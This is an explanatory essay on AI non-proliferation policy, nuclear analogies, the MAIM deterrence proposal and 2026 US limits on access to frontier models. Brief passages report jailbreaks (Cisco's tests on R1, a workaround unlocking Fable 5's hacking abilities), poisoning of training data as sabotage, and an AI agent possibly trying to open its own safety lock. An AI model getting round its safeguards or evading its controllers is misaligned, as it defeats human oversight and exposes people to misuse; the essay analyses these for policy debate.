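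The release of DeepSeek's R1 made non-proliferation look harder to achieve and, to those who feared misuse, more necessary. Amodei, who favoured restriction, argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the general fall in prices, and that controls on chip exports therefore mattered more than before. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1, using known tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and it complied with all of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites R1 as a case in which better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the safeguards are weak.

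### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University conclude that governments should not attempt non-proliferation. They argue that AI, like electricity, could transform society, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products adopted. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, caution slows adoption further.

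They also doubt that intelligence by itself gives a system power. People already use audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs to control things they do not fully understand, and would have good commercial reasons to use them with AI.

Their policy is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers, where the fraud becomes visible. Non-proliferation would require every capable developer to comply. It would also leave a few companies as single points of failure, and people would have less experience of defending themselves if a model leaked. Resilience is useful whether or not the models spread, which is a strong point in its favour after DeepSeek. It is less convincing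 for an engineered disease, where one failure of defence could kill millions before anyone learned from it.

The writer Scott Alexander replied in July 2025 for the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. He argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers' approval. He added that slow adoption by hospitals would not delay AI companies that used their own systems to do AI research. If that research sped up enough, the systems might become dangerous before most of the economy had adopted them.

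In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed, mainly about whether it would arrive soon.

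## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons, 2024 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity, but the atomic bomb was the more popular comparison in Washington. In 2023 people mentioned nuclear war to explain why AI frightened them, but by the end of 2024 some officials were citing the Manhattan Project as a reason to build AI faster.

In 2024, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both remarks in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, including the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Some writers welcome the comparison. Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* that AI belongs with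 nuclear weapons rather than electrification, because both carry risks that countries have to manage together and both began with brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

Warnings about AI and arguments for racing to build it draw on different parts of the history of nuclear weapons. Many who signed the extinction statement feared a system nobody could control, and building one first would not remove that danger. The commission feared that China would develop advanced AI first. A government can hold both fears, but moving faster addresses only the fear about China and probably leaves less time to make the system safe.

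### An American project and the Chinese response

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) used nuclear history to argue against an American crash programme. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They imagine the programme as a compound in the American desert, where the government would gather leading researchers and use the Defense Production Act to supply chips. They argue that satellites could easily spot the compound, missiles could destroy it, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

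Their main objection is that the commission's plan assumes China would wait while the project went ahead. If the project built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the United States might gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to dictate terms to every other country. If the project lost control, people everywhere would be in danger. Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project in either case, and would have to act before it finished.

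Hendrycks and his co-authors give two reasons why a lead in AI might matter so much. One is that AI might upset the nuclear balance. Nuclear powers can retaliate after a surprise attack partly because submarines are hard to find, and AI might reveal where they are. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, AI would help people hide weapons as well as find them, for instance by steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The essay predicts that the old contest between hiding and finding weapons will speed up, and that any advantage might be brief and hard to measure.

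The other reason is recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

They also reject a voluntary pause in favor of deterrence, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause and no country could confirm that the others had stopped.

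### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to start one. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an equivalent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any power that fears a rival's AI project threatens to disable it, and knows that others may do the same to its own. The threat is mainly against the project itself, not against cities. They set out how attacks might escalate:

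| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's parameters, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or the plants that power them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

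They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent for covert sabotage. Training runs often turn out worse than expected for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realize that someone had sabotaged one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the major powers, because attacking a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. A developer could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

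Governments would still have to maintain deterrence. Each would have to know that the others were willing to attack and what would provoke them. Developers would build large data centres far from cities, and governments would agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

Above all, governments would need to distinguish a project aimed at superintelligence from a data centre running an ordinary chatbot. They would spy on each other, and the threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand inspections. Eventually an AI system might inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility met the rules. Governments might also install switches to shut projects down jointly.

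Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope countries that grow rich from AI will come to trust one another enough to develop superintelligence slowly, with joint supervision and an agreed division of the benefits.

### Why the standoff might not hold

MAD deters nuclear attack, which nobody could miss, while MAIM deters research, which can go unnoticed. In 1949 paper filters on American and British aircraft caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, yet some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more intelligence. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no comparable signal of the first superintelligence, and that people may recognize it only gradually. DeepSeek's success had already shown how badly outsiders can misjudge a competitor's progress.

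This uncertainty matters more if progress is fast. If a project were advancing ten times as fast as usual, a rival that took three months to notice would have missed the equivalent of two and a half years of research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fully automated AI research destabilizing but accept people using AI to help with research. A company could move gradually from AI-assisted to fully automated research, perhaps without telling its own government, and a rival would have to decide at what point to attack.

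*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, which would slow both sides instead of speeding them up. Deterrence would deserve particular attention if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead was near. But threats of sabotage could escalate into war, and they would probably only delay advanced AI. They also work best while sabotage is easy. If developers learned to keep out hackers and spies, a rival could threaten only a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

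Sabotage might make an AI system less safe. Someone who poisons training data hopes to produce a weak system, but might produce a capable one with damaged safeguards. The Modern War Institute essay raises this danger for AI connected to nuclear forces, and suggests that nuclear powers may eventually agree not to interfere with such systems. If the danger also applies to training, the covert early stages of MAIM could cause the loss of control that its threats are supposed to prevent.

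The nuclear record also gives MAIM only limited support. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both built the bomb. The attacks that did take place were against weaker countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. The United States and China, by contrast, could each retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less provocative than bombs, so the early stages of MAIM remain plausible. It is much less certain that either government would go further, and deterrence depends on each believing that the other would.

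### Where the two technologies differ

Plans to deter or restrict AI can succeed only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in particular ways. AI could be as dangerous as a nuclear bomb but much harder to control.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, though developers keep needing fewer for the same result |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a model's parameters can copy them like any other file |
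| Detection | Radiation, test explosions, large plants | Large data centres are visible, but chips and software are easy to hide |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity, which a country can produce without making bomb material | Almost any kind of work, often with the same model that could do harm |
| Value of an old version | Very high | Falls as better models appear |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies |
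| Agreement about the danger | Broad since Hiroshima | Disputed |
| Ability to act | None | Present in AI agents, and growing |

AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons in its dependence on a scarce input, which for AI is computing power. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips.

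Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue that AI has no input that a group of countries could reliably withhold from everyone else (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, AI Frontiers, June 2025). Smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers will probably catch up, and better methods reduce the need for chips.

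Nuclear controls have survived some of the same pressures. Few countries have built a bomb since centrifuges made enrichment about 50 times as efficient. But centrifuges did not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs, and AI methods are improving far more quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold improvement each year, which would make AI methods 50 times as efficient in a little over two years. Controlling chips therefore seems more like a way to gain time than a lasting barrier, and Horowitz and Kahn see export controls the same way.

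A greater difference is that trained AI models can be copied. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour using chips as a point of control, accept two limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and publishing a trained model's parameters gives everyone the product of all the chips used to train it, which has no nuclear equivalent. Gibbons quotes a similar point from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that nothing in the nuclear world compares with giving the public a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

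Restricting AI would also give up more benefits than restricting nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the United States can offer it without spreading nuclear weapons. It has agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which they may receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero find no similar line between peaceful and harmful AI, because a system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Removing the harmful ability might also remove the useful one.

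Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, whereas an AI model is valuable only to the extent that it performs well. They concede that superintelligence might be different if whoever built it first gained a permanent advantage, but they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea. Much of their disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arises because Horowitz and Kahn are describing the AI that businesses already use, while MAIM concerns a system that nobody has built. A government could reasonably treat ordinary models like any other software and still want special arrangements for a project that might lead to superintelligence, provided it could recognize such a project.

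### Who decides, and what can act

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. To run an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American government would first have to take over the companies' work or start again without it, a large step that the comparison leaves out.

Gibbons finds a more useful resemblance in the power both technologies give to individuals. An American president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might harm millions, though the harm would come later and less directly, through people who misuse the model. In both cases many Americans dislike leaving the decision to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed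 countries several people share the decision.

This part of the comparison counts against the commission's plan. A single government project would move decisions about advanced AI from several executives to the government, and possibly to the president alone, who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons. Nuclear command provides at least as strong a case for requiring more than one person's consent as for reducing the number of projects.

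An AI system might also make harmful decisions itself. The Modern War Institute essay says people in the Cold War feared setting off a doomsday device by accident, but that device would have been a simple machine with no aims. Keeping nuclear weapons safe means controlling the people around them, through orders, locks and treaties, while with advanced AI, people may also have to control a system that can outwit them.

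One popular nuclear precedent for AI safety is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized people from using a weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, wanted an equivalent for AI, a safety measure that each country would be glad for its rivals to have. But the precedent is limited because an AI agent, unlike a bomb, might try to open its own lock. An AI safety measure would also be harder to share. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, which found that a country could not simply hand over information about complex technology. The two sides had to work closely together, and each risked revealing secrets.

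### An IAEA for AI

Demis Hassabis, like Sam Altman, has pointed to the IAEA as a model for supervising AI. Such an agency would track chips instead of nuclear material. The proposal is one of the most frequently discussed in Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and most of the works that analyse it also stress its limits. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and AI may change faster than an international body can respond. Also, no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face the same danger.

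The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough nuclear material to make a bomb. An AI agency might similarly try to detect the loss of enough chips to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, which is about 24,000 H100s. If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, the same result would take about 4,000 chips after one year, 670 after two and 110 after three. The agency would have to detect much smaller losses each year to guard against the same dangerous capability.

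Two proposals draw more on the non-proliferation system as a whole than on the agency that checks compliance. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest "NPT+", in which only some countries would have the most advanced AI, all would accept limits on its use, and those without it would share the benefits. O'Keefe proposes "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own frontier developers, share their gains from AI, and jointly restrict supplies to non-members. Like the NPT, both proposals offer benefits in return for restraint, but they would also create a club of leading countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that non-members may resent this, as many resent the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the powers will agree on anything similar until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

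Horowitz and Kahn want governments to stop trying to base AI governance on nuclear controls. They compare the non-proliferation system to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They prefer bodies that make widely available technologies safer, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, because governments already have rules for most of the places where people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Like Ng's proposal, those rules would do little about an AI model that escaped during testing.

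Klyman and Piliero use agreements about conduct as models for AI. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but promised to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could give notice of serious AI incidents or large training runs in the same way. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise developers. Such agreements remain useful for a long time because they do not depend on any particular technology. But they rely heavily on good faith unless someone can check what the other side is doing.

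### Whether inspectors could verify the rules

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the strongest case for borrowing from nuclear inspection. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. The proposal applies only to training that needs thousands of specialized chips. Each chip would contain a device that helped inspectors check how the chip was used, for example by keeping a record that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that the devices still worked, then use the records to see whether the training had followed the rules.

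Baker considers the main objections and finds a nuclear precedent for overcoming each of them:

- **Secrecy.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under a later treaty, New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.
- **Cost.** By Baker's rough estimate, the inspections themselves would cost about as much as countries already accept for nuclear material, or less. Building the new devices into chips would add to that.
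- **Law and custom.** Governments once regarded surprise inspections as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. They accepted them after decades of experience with weaker systems, which at first covered only research reactors.

The record of nuclear inspection is also better than its critics often suggest. No country has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, although seven non-nuclear members tried. A network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind, but weaker systems missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

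Few countries have tested the strongest inspection systems, however. Of the states that accepted the IAEA's wider inspections, only Iran is known to have pursued a weapon while subject to them. The agency discovered that Iran had undeclared nuclear material but could not establish the details. Even ordinary cases take a long time to check. For 2021, inspectors had not finished checking for secret activities in 60 of the 132 countries with wider inspections.

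Baker's optimistic conclusion depends on preparation. Engineers would first have to invent affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would also need a modest inspection system that they could strengthen quickly when political support appeared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's fastest improvements were those it already had the authority to make.

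The argument has a gap even if governments make those preparations. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if at least one successful nuclear agreement faced something as bad. That can show that governments have overcome each obstacle somewhere, but an AI treaty might face all of them at once. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the nuclear test ban to explain why this matters. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors might be spies. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the American government wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

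Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance. More access would give each side more confidence but would also reveal more secrets. Hiding those secrets would leave more doubt, which opponents of the treaty could use to demand more access. Better AI tools would not solve the problem, because an analyst could use them both to catch cheating and to work out what a laboratory was doing.

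The arrangement Daley has in mind would warn each country of its rival's progress without limiting that progress. It could work if neither country expected a short lead to become permanent, but a leader that did expect this would have no reason to give up its advantage. This is a problem for MAIM, because the belief that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance is also what makes monitoring seem most urgent. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the threat of sabotage could force the leader to agree, but inspections would then depend on the same threats they were meant to make less dangerous.

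### Whether a bad match can still be useful

Hatz answers critics of the nuclear comparison differently, arguing that most of the scholars in a review of 43 works do not need the two technologies to be very similar. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works about AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on nuclear history or policy, and found others through their references. The works deal with four problems: the early development of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

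Hatz identifies three ways the nuclear comparison remains useful despite the differences. First, nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing a dangerous competition. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of companies racing for a patent, and found that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Second, nuclear history provides warnings, including policies that would fail for AI because it differs from nuclear weapons. Third, the plans of 1946 make bold proposals easier to discuss, since they show that serious people once considered placing a whole technology under international control.

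This is a good defence of careful scholarship but a weaker one of the comparison in general, partly because of how Hatz chose the works. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Work by writers who thought the whole comparison a mistake would often have been excluded on one of these grounds. The review therefore shows how people use the comparison once they have chosen it, but offers little evidence on whether they would have learned more from aviation or biological weapons.

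Politicians also use the comparison differently from scholars. A cautious reader of nuclear history would have learned from the Baruch Plan that a rival will resist an arrangement that makes one country's lead permanent, but the commission took from the same decade the idea of a race to be won. The comparison can make radical proposals respectable, which is not always a benefit, because it helps proposals for a new Manhattan Project as much as those for a new Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

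Critics disagree about which mistake the comparison encourages. The essay from CISAC, Stanford's security centre, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. The historian Adam Tooze thinks such comparisons are too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he observes that people who invoke the nuclear arms race know that governments managed it and that the West won the Cold War, so the comparison implies a happy ending. Both can be right, since remembering a nuclear danger that the world survived might persuade a government to take risks it would otherwise avoid. The Cold War is also only one case, so it can't show how much of the outcome was luck.

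Nuclear power may be a better guide than nuclear weapons. The works on domestic safety are among the most optimistic in Hatz's review, and their proposals need less agreement between rivals. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show in advance that certain risks were below a set limit, as nuclear regulators require of power stations. Ortega recommends a system for reporting accidents and near misses, with companies deciding beforehand what counts as either. Other researchers want regulators to supervise an AI system throughout its life, including its development and testing.

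The nuclear policy specialists Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda also put this work first. In their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing an international system. After examining command, safety and the talk of a new Manhattan Project, Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a government that believed it was in a race would find it hard to allow that time.

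## Limits on access to the strongest models in 2026

By the start of 2026, no government had adopted any of the plans for confining advanced AI to a few developers. Access to the strongest models still narrowed that year because of one company's caution, an executive order, a letter from the US Commerce Department and a request to OpenAI. These measures limited who could use finished models but left companies free to train new ones. They were prompted more by fear of hacking, a form of misuse, than by fear of extinction.

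### Anthropic's restricted releases

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but would not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to use it for defensive work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

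Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company invited about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements. Finding so many flaws shows why a head start was worth having, but the total does not show how many the partners had repaired. A small software firm outside the programme had to hope that a participant would check the code the firm relied on.

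A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after judging that no safeguards were good enough for a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was a version of the new Mythos 5 with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 itself only to vetted partners.

### The order of 2 June

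President Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order on advanced AI. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners, although some press accounts treat the 30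 days as the longest possible delay before public release. The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

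The two sides disagreed about the cause. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell who was right about the workaround.

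The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. It regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Commerce cited. One comes from a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

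Neither fit easily. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The department also used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. The category that would have covered model parameters came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

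An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

On 26 June Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, so the more capable model came back first. The permission included foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on LessWrong, complained that more than 100 American institutions had Mythos while the public had neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's newest model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and Anthropic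 restored access the next day.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

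OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who the partners were. It objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that this would keep the best tools from ordinary users, people defending computer systems and partners abroad. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, after tests by a Commerce Department centre. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

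| Model | Period in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | From early April | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June |
| Fable 5 | 9 to 12 June | The public |
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | 26 June to 1 July | More than 100 American institutions |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to at least 8 July | About 20 companies |

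### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for the legal publication *Lawfare*. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center, he argues that no single step created a licence, but that by August the government was deciding what standard a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. He argues that the request to OpenAI needed no legal force because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

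Other critics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that its author had predicted the order would lead to involuntary pre-approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

The America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump officials, defends the order as a way to standardise what companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had a programme that gave trusted defenders access to models before the public. The institute's account fairly describes the order's text and Project Glasswing, but it does not cover the events of 12 June, when the government overruled a company that had already released its model.

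Only the letter to Anthropic, which required a licence for foreign access, was "licensing" in the legal sense. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model to Americans. In practice, though, the companies had little choice, and they lacked the protections that usually come with a licence. Altman's 2023 proposal included written standards, but in 2026 developers had no public test to pass and no clear way to appeal.

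Favouritism is hard to rule out. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and some observers suspected that Commerce had singled the company out. OpenAI's similar treatment two weeks later is some evidence against this, although OpenAI received a request about an unreleased model, while Anthropic lost two models already in use. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model, or holding back a company that competes with one of the president's investments. There is no evidence that either has happened. Conner would let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided that they disclosed the decision, courts could review it, and perhaps Congress could override it.

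### A framework few people have read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August. Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the administration discussed it on 4 August with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Companies that were not invited knew almost nothing about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

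Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret favours the large companies that have seen the rules, since the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Even if the rules are fair, a company that knows the threshold can plan its tests and launch date, while a smaller rival may not find out that its model is covered until it is ready to sell it.

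Outside researchers also object to the secrecy. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were using them, "we wouldn't know" (AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*). Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards the White House used. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

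A published hacking test might help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it, which justifies hiding the test questions but not the procedure. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of compute or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

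Foreign governments were as uncertain as small companies. In August nobody outside the process knew whether an ally could count as a trusted partner, and the June export order had made no exception for allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use these models have moved out of open politics and into national security, where companies and governments make them case by case. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) predicts a commercial cost, because foreign customers who cannot rely on American models may buy Chinese ones. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting access would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

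### The open-weights letter and Chinese models

The framework covers only closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Officials told companies that the framework might cover open models later, according to sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). By then a separate argument had begun over Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

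Around 20 July, news reports said the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, first signed by 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that people can download, but does not mention China, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

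The signatories argued that American leadership would depend less on owning the best model than on spreading open models throughout the economy. They said open models helped start-ups and strengthened cybersecurity, and that closed models were not inherently safe because they too could be breached or misused. They accepted that unlawfully extracting value from closed models was a legitimate concern, but wanted narrow legal remedies. Huang compared the dispute to early doubts about open-source software, which later became part of the internet's foundation (Fortune (2026)).

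Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, Meta and Mistral have published their own, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that use them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Within three days OpenAI and Google had also signed, but Anthropic had not (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and there were more than 270 by the next day.

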